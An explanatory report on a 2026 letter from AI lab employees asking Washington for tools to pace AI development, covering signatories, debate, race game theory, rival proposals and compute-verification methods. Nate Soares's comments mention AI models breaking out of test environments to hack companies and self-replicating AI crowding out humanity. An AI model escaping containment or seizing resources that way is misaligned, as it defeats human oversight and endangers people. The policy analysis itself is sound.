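The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that there were 1,324 by 2 August. News stories that mention more than 1,100, 1,200 or 1,300 employees all refer to the same letter.

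Akrolsmir's launch-day copy of the letter lists 867 signatories by name and 267, nearly a quarter of the total, as anonymous. Almost half of all signatories came from Anthropic. A handful came from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, and at least one each came from Microsoft and Amazon. Mowshowitz thought the only conspicuous absence was SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's xAI.

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's employees had signed. On the evening of 28 July, he counted the matches for each company's name on the letter's web page and divided that count by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn. His figures, which Mowshowitz reproduced, are in the last three columns.

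| Company | Signatories in akrolsmir's copy | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 191 (all of Google) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not given | not given |

The LinkedIn numbers are a weak basis for percentages. Some people leave a job without updating their profile, others have no profile, and contractors may list the company they work for as their employer. The Google DeepMind percentage also looks too high, because Trask seems to have divided signatories from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. The letter lists most of Google's signatories simply under "Google", and one of them, Toby Scales, works for Google Cloud.

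The order of the companies is more reliable than the percentages. For Anthropic's true share to be as low as OpenAI's, Anthropic would need about three times as many employees as LinkedIn showed. The meaning of the overall 4% figure is less clear. It covers recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, and people had been able to sign for less than a day. Those who had not signed might have disagreed with the letter or not yet seen it. Mowshowitz observed that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed.

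"Worker petition" is an awkward description of the letter because some of its signatories help decide how fast their companies develop AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta's AI division (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman), and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI chief scientist who had moved to Safe Superintelligence, was on the list by 2 August. Most of the other signatories have no such role. They include a network engineer, a recruiter and several people in sales.

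Workers usually petition their employer. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, citing the OpenAI staff letter that helped bring Altman back after the board removed him. In July 2026, the management of two companies agreed with the petition, but Meta was closer to the usual case of employees pressing their management. The Next Web reported that Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

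Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, writing "We support this petition". It noted that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed, and it welcomed the "broad agreement across the field". The endorsement committed Anthropic to little new, since the company had already said in June that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. OpenAI said any need for pacing would come "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to work led by the US government.

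### Why they turned to government

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wanted people to have longer to prepare for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI gets better and better at creating better AI, but he saw nobody who would stop alone. He compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Vie McCoy, who opposes stopping altogether, supported the letter because it asked the government to do something the laboratories could not do on their own.

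This argument supports having an outside coordinator but does not by itself show that the coordinator should be a government. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, gave a reason for choosing a government when he wrote that decisions about the pace of progress should go through democratic processes rather than be left to individual laboratories. He wanted the United States to start by making its own companies disclose more about their training runs, internal use of new models and safeguards, because the public can't decide about things it doesn't know. But transparency would not end an international race, so he also wanted countries to develop ways to check that each was keeping its promises. He thought the work was urgent because many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

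Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when slowing AI development would be necessary, but he said "we need a plan" for how to do it and thought it would be negligent not to have one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that a change of pace might be necessary and would be hard to coordinate, so having the option was "obviously good". He was also glad that people across the laboratories agreed.

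Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misalignment, expected new models that significantly raised the stakes of misuse and misalignment to come out every couple of weeks. He feared that safety work would fall behind. He wrote that people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", and that neither would be possible at short notice without trust and infrastructure.

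Carroll and Ball signed the same text, although Ball had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still faster than today's. Signatories also disagreed about the current pace. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was yet advancing dangerously fast. Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, thought a careless attempt at pacing might do more harm than good, and signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. The number of signatures therefore measures support for preparing for a slowdown, not for carrying one out or for any particular kind.

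Not all the signatories wanted to wait for the government. Schulman hoped that the laboratories would start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily "even before the USG [US government] gets involved". He signed partly because the letter would help create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in both China and the United States knew that the others also wanted to slow down.

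This reason for signing doesn't depend on the US government acting. In some versions of the race problem, each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. More than 1,100 signatures from employees of rival companies are some evidence that this trust would be justified. They are weaker evidence about China, because the named signatories mostly worked for American companies.

### Does the letter understate the danger?

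Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, commented on the letter clause by clause, and Mowshowitz reproduced his comments with replies. Soares thought the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He objected mainly to the opening line about a better future that is "not guaranteed". He said some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20% and others at more than 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

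Soares also disliked the phrase "address emerging risks". A member of the public might take it to mean models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, while a signatory might mean future AI systems that replicate themselves and crowd out humanity. He saw little use in security measures or oversight once recursive self-improvement was under way. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

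Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He also found the opening line disappointing and preferred Soares's sentence about stopping. But he thought the organisers were right to leave out the word "stop", because many people would not have signed a letter that included it. He called the vagueness about emerging risks deliberate, since it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. He thought Soares was too cynical about security and oversight, because such measures can be necessary even if they are not enough.

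Some signatories held views closer to Soares's than the letter's tone suggested. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quoted in August, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he warned that his numbers changed from day to day. He thought the letter was probably close to the strongest that so many people would sign.

The comments support Mowshowitz's reply. Someone like Hadfield, who did not yet consider the pace of AI dangerous, could hardly have signed a letter that began with a 40% chance of extinction. But the softer wording also means that a member of Congress who reads only the letter will not learn that some signers fear AI could kill everyone.

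### The missing intervention

According to Mowshowitz, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made the more practical criticism that the letter does not say what form an intervention would take or offer evidence strong enough to convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter lacked both but thought including either would have been a serious mistake.

He is probably right about the intervention. Surraco wanted binding rules, and Schulman wanted companies to start voluntarily. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted, was deeply wary of what any government might do with such powerful technology. The letter would have lost some of these supporters if it had chosen among their positions.

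Still, it is hard to build enforcement tools without knowing what limit they would enforce. Inspectors would need to measure the computing that goes into a training run to enforce a cap on computing power, but they would have to examine a company's daily work to enforce a limit on how much research AI systems do. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta who signed the letter, wrote that "much more clarity" would be necessary about what pacing means. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who also signed, was not sure that automated research was the right thing to pace, or the only one.

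Others soon tried to define pacing. Fist and Khan proposed first identifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, using carefully set thresholds, and then encouraging companies to move people and computing power from that work into safety research and into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under this definition, companies could pace automated research without slowing innovation overall. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing by when developers in a given country or worldwide build AI above a specified level of capability. It also suggested that the United States might begin with domestic rules and extend them internationally later, whereas the letter had asked for an international effort from the start.

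The lack of evidence is harder to excuse because the signatories are asking readers to trust them. One anonymous Anthropic employee commented that many politicians still suspected that talk of AI's capabilities was marketing, while the debate inside the companies was over when AI would be advancing itself beyond human control, "in two years or four". A letter signed by employees of those same companies gives such politicians little reason to change their minds. Fist's institute, IFP, examined the evidence in a longer report. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still recommended some preparation.

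### Whether Washington would want to help

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a simpler objection. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as The Next Web reported. This is a fair challenge to Amodei, but much less fair to a software engineer at Google. According to the letter, competitive pressure puts a company that stops alone at too great a disadvantage. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed in August. He thought the situation had become so dangerous that it was no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and that if one laboratory stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks before.

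The Next Web also reported the suspicion that large companies were seeking rules to keep smaller competitors out, but called it a charge, "not a proven motive". The letter requests no rules, so it provides little evidence for this suspicion. The tools might still lead to rules that favour the largest companies, and the signatories offered no safeguard against that. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, who signed the letter, thought many slowdown proposals would concentrate power. He wanted work to begin early so that people would have time to design something better.

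The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American laboratories paced themselves. The signatories had already partly addressed this question by asking for an international effort, and Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed on the understanding that the United States should not slow down while its competitors continued. But the plan therefore depended on the Trump administration, which had argued that international AI governance would hobble the United States against China. Engadget called the appeal "a gesture they must know is futile", but acknowledged that the growing number of security incidents might change something.

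A reader of Mowshowitz's post likewise argued that the US government would not give international bodies control over important decisions, least of all about a key military technology. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons but had little influence over policy despite having helped build the bomb.

The letter doesn't ask Washington to cede anything, because a country can help develop verification methods and still decide for itself whether to join an agreement that uses them. The objection would be stronger later, when an agreement might limit what American companies could build. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed about the influence of such letters. This reader wrote that policymakers know they don't know what matters in AI, so a credible public signal gives them cover to take "a much wider variety of actions".

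## How the two mechanisms differ and why each side preferred its own

The two mechanisms are distinct, but their supporters overlapped. Altman agreed with much of the employees' letter, while some who signed it hoped that companies would start without the government. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, which did not name its source, Altman wanted the government, rather than any one company, to hold the tools for pacing AI development and decide when to use them. People disagreed more about whether it was worse for powerful AI to spread before anyone could control it or for a few people to control all of it.

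### Three ways of slowing down

The table compares voluntary pacing, the government-backed pacing the employees asked for, and a government-mandated slowdown. "Left blank" means the July proposals did not cover that point. No company leader proposed a legal limit on the pace of development that month, so the last column describes how such a law would normally work.

| | Voluntary pacing | The letter's government-backed pacing | Government-mandated slowdown |
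|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Each company, or several together | Left blank | A legislature or regulator |
| **Whom it binds** | Nobody, since a company can withdraw | Left blank | Every developer the law covers |
| **What triggers it** | Left blank, beyond "new capability levels" | Left blank, beyond a possible need to "buy time" | A threshold or order set out in law |
| **Who checks** | Left blank | Left blank, though the tools should make checking possible | A public agency or approved inspectors |
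| **What a breach costs** | Reputation, and rivals may start racing again | Left blank | Fines, or loss of the right to train or sell |
| **How fast it can start** | The same day for one company, longer for a group | Once the tools exist, with no date given | Months or years for a new law, but overnight if an existing power fits |
| **Whether it reaches China** | Only if Chinese companies join | Intended, through an international effort | Only through a treaty or control of chips and markets |
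| **Whether it reaches open-weight developers** | Only those that join | Left blank | Those within the law's reach, but not models they have already released |

The letter leaves details unspecified because it asked only for somebody to build the tools. The lack of a stated trigger is a bigger problem for voluntary pacing, since a company could begin tomorrow. If a company never says what would make it slow down, outsiders can't tell whether it is waiting for the right moment or has no intention of slowing.

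### Penalties and retaliation

In the simple version of the race problem, each company gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. Whatever its rival does, a company gets one more point by racing than by slowing down.

Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a company that races, and a company they catch loses p points. The average penalty for racing is then q × p, so slowing becomes the better choice when q × p exceeds 1. The penalty has to be more than 2 points if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and more than 10 if they catch one in ten. Poor inspection therefore requires very harsh penalties, which a government may not want to impose on companies that support much of the stock market.

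The tools that the employees asked for would mainly raise q, the chance of detecting a breach. Somebody would still have to impose the penalty, p, because even perfect inspection changes nothing in a single round if a breach carries no penalty.

But companies face this choice again with each new generation of models, so they can punish each other for racing. Suppose each company slows until it sees the other race, and then races for good. A company that keeps to the slowdown gets 3 points every round. One that breaks it gets 4 points once and 1 point in every later round, so compared with slowing, it gains 1 point at first and then loses 2 points per round.

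Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the company cares about the future. Let d be today's value of a point in the next round, so d = 0.5 means that point is worth half as much as a point now. The later losses total 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + …, which equals 2d/(1 − d). This is at least as large as the 1-point gain when d is one third or more. A joint slowdown can therefore hold without any legal penalty, even between companies that aren't especially patient.

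This works only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing. If a breach takes two rounds to notice, the company that cheats collects 4 points twice, and the required weight rises from 0.33 to 0.58. If it takes four rounds, the required weight is 0.76.

It also works only if the companies expect another round. A company that thinks the next model will settle the race for good has little reason to fear retaliation, so its d is close to zero. Recursive self-improvement is the development most likely to make a company think that way, so a voluntary agreement would be weakest when its signatories thought it most necessary.

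### The developer that keeps racing

The example can also include an outsider that ignores the agreement and can't be penalized. In this version, a company that slows loses some points because the outsider catches up, but a company that races loses none to the outsider.

| Cost of the outsider to a company that slows | What each company gets from a joint slowdown | Penalty needed (q × p) | Weight on the next round needed (d) |
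|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | More than 1 | At least 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | More than 2 | At least 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | More than 3 | No weight below 1 is enough |

In the last row, a joint slowdown is worth no more to the companies than a race, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter them from racing. A government could still make them slow down with a large enough penalty, but they would gain nothing from the slowdown and would probably lobby against it. The best argument for an international effort is that an agreement covering the outsider would restore the conditions in the first row.

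*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example involving countries. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. If American leaders think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of their own, they will go ahead despite the 10% risk. By the same reasoning, an agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10% would reverse their decision.

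The developer that stays outside a slowdown is often the one that is behind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose between pausing and racing, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one of the four situations they found, "Subversion", the leader is worried enough to pause, but the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and races. The temptation for both to race is strongest when they are nearly level. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, but the team still thought there was limited room for one at present.

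Any large American company that refused to join a voluntary agreement would have the same effect on the others as a Chinese company that stayed out, and Meta's chief executive was openly hostile to slowing down. A US law could bind the American company but not the Chinese one.

### When trust might be enough

Some people deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger to the winner cuts the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2, each company does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a trust dilemma.

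A company that thinks its rival will slow with probability x can expect 3x points from slowing and 1 + x from racing, so slowing is better when x is more than one half. If a penalty reduces the payoff from racing by half a point on average, the company needs only 25% confidence that its rival will slow. Government backing could therefore persuade companies to slow down well before it was strong enough to force them to.

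Katzke and Futerman believe the contest between the United States and China is an assurance game. In their illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state if the chance that the other will also hold back is even slightly more than 11%. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority must also accept that a race for it could provoke a war, end in loss of control or destroy democracy at home. They suggest that one side could promise to hold back if the other does, which is roughly what Anthropic had offered its rivals in June.

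Their argument is harder to apply to companies. Nobody bombs a company's data centres to stop it from winning market share, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In the model, each company can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

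If that risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. If it is high, pacing is stable and racing at full speed is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other.

In the model, α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β is the rate at which it falls with its rival's capability, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development. Pacing becomes possible when the risk reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being stable when the risk exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Raising g to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes companies more willing to pace themselves, as does giving more weight to future profits.

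In the middle range, the leading company's best choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a case in which the leader slows briefly to let its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe. If the rival is certain to keep racing, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is about 1.5%, but a company that cares only about profit would still race.

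Low risk may be the most troubling case for supporters of voluntary pacing. Below the lower boundary, the companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so more trust would not help. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a similar feature. Two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 each before accounting for the chance of disaster. They are therefore better off racing unless that chance exceeds about 13%. A disaster at an AI company could also harm millions of people who have no share in its profits. A risk worth taking for the companies might be far too high for everyone else, which is a reason for government to intervene even if the companies trust each other completely.

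### The case for voluntary action, and Musk's peer review

Speed is the main advantage of the voluntary route. A company can stop a training run on the day it becomes worried, as OpenAI's pause suggests, and it can limit the pause to the kind of training that worries it. Legislators would have to define that training in advance, and their definition might be out of date by the time it became law.

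Elon Musk wanted an informal version of this for releases. In an interview with *The Economist* published on 23 July, he proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and give rivals a week or two of access to new models before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would act only if a company was not dealing with a problem another had flagged. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that he wanted this to start "immediately" and thought even six months was a long delay.

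Musk doubted that officials who don't build frontier AI could judge whether a model was fit for release. His doubt is reasonable, since rival companies employ many of the people best able to find a model's faults. But rivals might exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor, or overlook one in the hope of similar treatment later. Musk's plan also needs the government to settle the hardest disputes, which is difficult if he is right to doubt its officials' judgment.

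Musk's plan could build on the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They don't share unreleased models, though, and Musk's xAI is not a member. His plan would go significantly further than the Forum does, but it would not be a slowdown, because a rival would see a finished model a week or two before release, possibly months after its developer had trained it.

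In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where rivals learn about progress only after a delay, those hidden months let a company build up a lead before anyone responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside them. The companies could arrange this among themselves, although competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other directly.

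A voluntary arrangement cannot stop a company from leaving. Third Way, an American think tank, objected that companies in the government's voluntary testing "can walk away at any time". A company is most likely to leave when it has just made a breakthrough, which is also when others would most want it to stay.

### The case for government, and Amodei's mandatory testing

Dario Amodei wanted a mechanism that companies could not leave. On 27 July, the day before he signed the employees' letter, he published a post for Anthropic about open-weight models. He was most afraid that an authoritarian government, above all China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He also feared that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that powerful models might be seriously misaligned.

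He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against smuggling, and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also supported mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

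Amodei called for mandatory testing rather than a mandatory slowdown. A company could train as fast as it liked and would have to wait only before release. His chip controls come closer to pacing, but they would slow only China. They would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down while an outsider keeps racing, without needing the outsider's agreement.

Amodei wrote that the testing would have to be global to be effective, so "even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. It may be hard to persuade Chinese leaders to accept common tests while trying to keep their country permanently behind, and he does not explain in the post how to do both.

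The post also does not specify what would happen to a model that failed. Amodei had argued in a June essay that governments should be able to block such models, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The rule's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI could finish its evaluations on time. Third Way considered CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable, systematic testing.

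Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, supported a stricter rule under which a company that could not meet the required safety standards would have to pause frontier training until it could. This would supply the trigger for a pause that the other proposals lacked, and would slow only the companies that had failed. But it would also make the safety tests far more important, giving companies strong reasons to influence who wrote them.

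Government can act quickly when it already has the legal powers it needs. In June, it used existing export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to two models in one evening. It moves slowly when it has to write a new law or negotiate with other countries. The June order also showed the danger of a fast decision with little explanation, since Anthropic disputed the reason for it and had to shut out every user to comply.

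Another concern is the concentration of power. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. They are writing about a national project to win a race, and they favour international limits partly to avoid one. Still, a government that can stop everyone else from training powerful AI might keep training its own. A slowdown that exempted military projects would leave this danger in place.

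### Zuckerberg's and Huang's case for wide access

Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, worried most about this kind of concentration. On 24 July Huang shared Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that 25 companies and organisations had signed. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since attackers can breach them and outsiders can't see when they go wrong. They also argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models that are just as good.

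The signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they thought the benefits to defenders outweighed these drawbacks. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely. He wrote that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. Both sides could be right about different threats, because a software company can send out a fix overnight, while vaccinating a country takes much longer.

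Huang went further in an interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), saying American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had no reason to fear open models, because people who try them often go on to pay for something better. Nvidia sells chips to all kinds of AI developers, so it benefits from having many of them.

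Zuckerberg explained his reasons on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. He applied the same reasoning to computer security and business. He thought the most dangerous course was for a company to train powerful models and keep them to itself, so in his view a slowdown that delayed only releases would make matters worse.

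He also wrote that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk, because a two-month lead is very valuable. But he acknowledged that if American companies were further ahead, taking more time might lead to safer solutions. On this point, he and supporters of pacing disagree mainly about how large the lead is.

His account of recursive self-improvement is harder to reconcile with his optimism. He accepts that any company that doesn't devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind, and that one self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same electricity and become more powerful than everyone else combined. He answers that companies like Meta should build enough computing capacity to keep up while using most of it for people's own goals. But if a hundredfold gain is possible, owning most of the world's computers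 might not be enough to keep power balanced. The employees feared a similar race but drew the opposite conclusion.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and urged governments to facilitate a pause (Fortune, 2026).

Zuckerberg wanted companies to give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, rather than wait until the model was finished. Companies would also provide engineers to help officials use them. He meant this to help officials fix security flaws without delaying anyone's access. It would also let them see training while it was happening, which a slowdown would need and which neither Musk's peer review nor Amodei's tests would do.

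### Do both routes protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of regulatory capture: using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that Anthropic could easily follow and smaller competitors could not. He said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Models would wait in line for approval while China carried on, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

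Park objected to both approaches, arguing that mandatory testing has costs that only large companies can afford and that self-regulation leaves control with the companies that build the systems.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which he said would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer.

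Kahn added that regulation and competition often coexist. He gave the example of San Francisco, which has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants, though he conceded that large chains comply more easily. The comparison is limited because there are already only a handful of frontier AI companies. He also pointed out that some of China's AI rules, such as those on identifying AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones.

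A slowdown affects competition differently from a test. If it limited only the most advanced developers, it would help smaller ones catch up, so it would be an odd way for a market leader to protect its position. If it stopped everyone at their current level, it would preserve the leader's advantage. If all the large companies slowed together, they could save a lot of money on computing power, so some of their gain might be profit rather than safety.

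Even with exemptions, some worries would remain. Smaller and open-source developers feared that even the government's voluntary reviews, which reportedly covered only closed models, would lead customers to prefer "government-approved" ones, according to Fortune (2026). A common test could also be harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a filter and monitor how people use the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An open-weight developer can't do either after release, and users can remove the model's safeguards. If testers account for that, the most capable open models may fail even when closed models with the same abilities pass. Amodei wanted testing to settle whether open models are more dangerous, but the answer would depend partly on whether testers tried removing the safeguards first.

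## What tools a government-backed slowdown would need

Researchers had already described in some detail the tools that the employees' letter left undefined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into four questions: whether developers have described their large computing jobs accurately, whether the models they describe comply with the rules, whether known data centres are running any large undeclared jobs, and whether anyone has a data centre that nobody knows about. A slowdown would also need someone to set the limit beforehand and respond if a developer breaks it.

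The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The letter called for less drastic measures, but a slowdown would need many of the same tools, with looser limits.

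### What a cap on computing would limit

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The number of operations equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run.

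An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 such chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) and achieves 40% of their full speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The example run is about 310 times the treaty's limit, which the company would reach in seven hours. A government that wanted only to slow development could set a higher cap, such as 10²⁶. The company would then have to stop after 29 days, or use about 32,000 chips for the full 90 days.

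The company could also try to split the run. Four runs of 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations would each be under a cap of 10²⁶. If they were four stages in training one model, the cap would work only if it counted every operation used to train that model. The draft addresses one version of this problem by separately limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. Four separate models are harder to deal with, because the company could train a fifth on their outputs and perhaps keep much of what all four had learned.

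Better algorithms weaken a cap even if everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match the example run after a little over five years. If algorithms improved twice as fast, so that the requirement fell to a ninth each year, it would take about two years and seven months. A cap therefore has to keep falling, or governments have to restrict research as well. The draft restricts research, though it acknowledges that doing so is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

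A government could instead require a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system or training run is acceptably safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from the institute, includes a first sketch of how to verify compliance with such a rule. Inspectors would have to judge the argument, which is harder than counting computing operations but more directly related to the danger.

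Nobody has yet chosen between such rules. Amodo, a hardware company that develops verification equipment, wrote after the July letter that it needed companies and governments to say which claims they most wanted to check. Some equipment can test several rules and some only one, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

### Finding the chips

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

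No such register of AI chips exists, but governments could start one with sales records, mandatory reporting and ordinary police powers. New chips are fairly easy to count because Taiwan makes most of them. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to find these too, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

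The limit of 16 chips would also have to shrink as algorithms improved. If it fell by two-thirds each year, it would be less than one H100 after three years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible.

### Measuring the work and checking the reports

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out what they are being used for. One method uses security features inside the chip to record its activity. Some of these features are already common, but not secure enough to rely on against a government determined to cheat. Scher and colleagues think robust versions are two to five years away, though weaker ones might be ready in months.

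Inspectors could also attach equipment to existing chips. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, while a power sensor measures how much electricity they use. Both are at the prototype stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), published in November, reports measurements on an Nvidia H200, including cases where the researchers hid training inside a workload declared as serving a model to users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from June, presents a schematic design for a device to record all of a cluster's traffic.

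The accuracy such equipment needs depends on the cap. If inspectors could account for the work in the example to within 5%, the company could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well below a cap of 10²⁶ but enough for 15 runs at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

Companies would report what they had done, but self-reporting does not replace outside checks, according to a United Nations (2025) brief on verification. Inspectors could check a report by repeating some of the work. The company would keep its code, data and a record of the traffic between its chips. Inspectors would pick pieces of the work at random, rerun them on a small cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 1% of the pieces are false and rerunning a false piece always exposes it, 100 reruns have a 63% chance of catching the company and 300 have a 95% chance.

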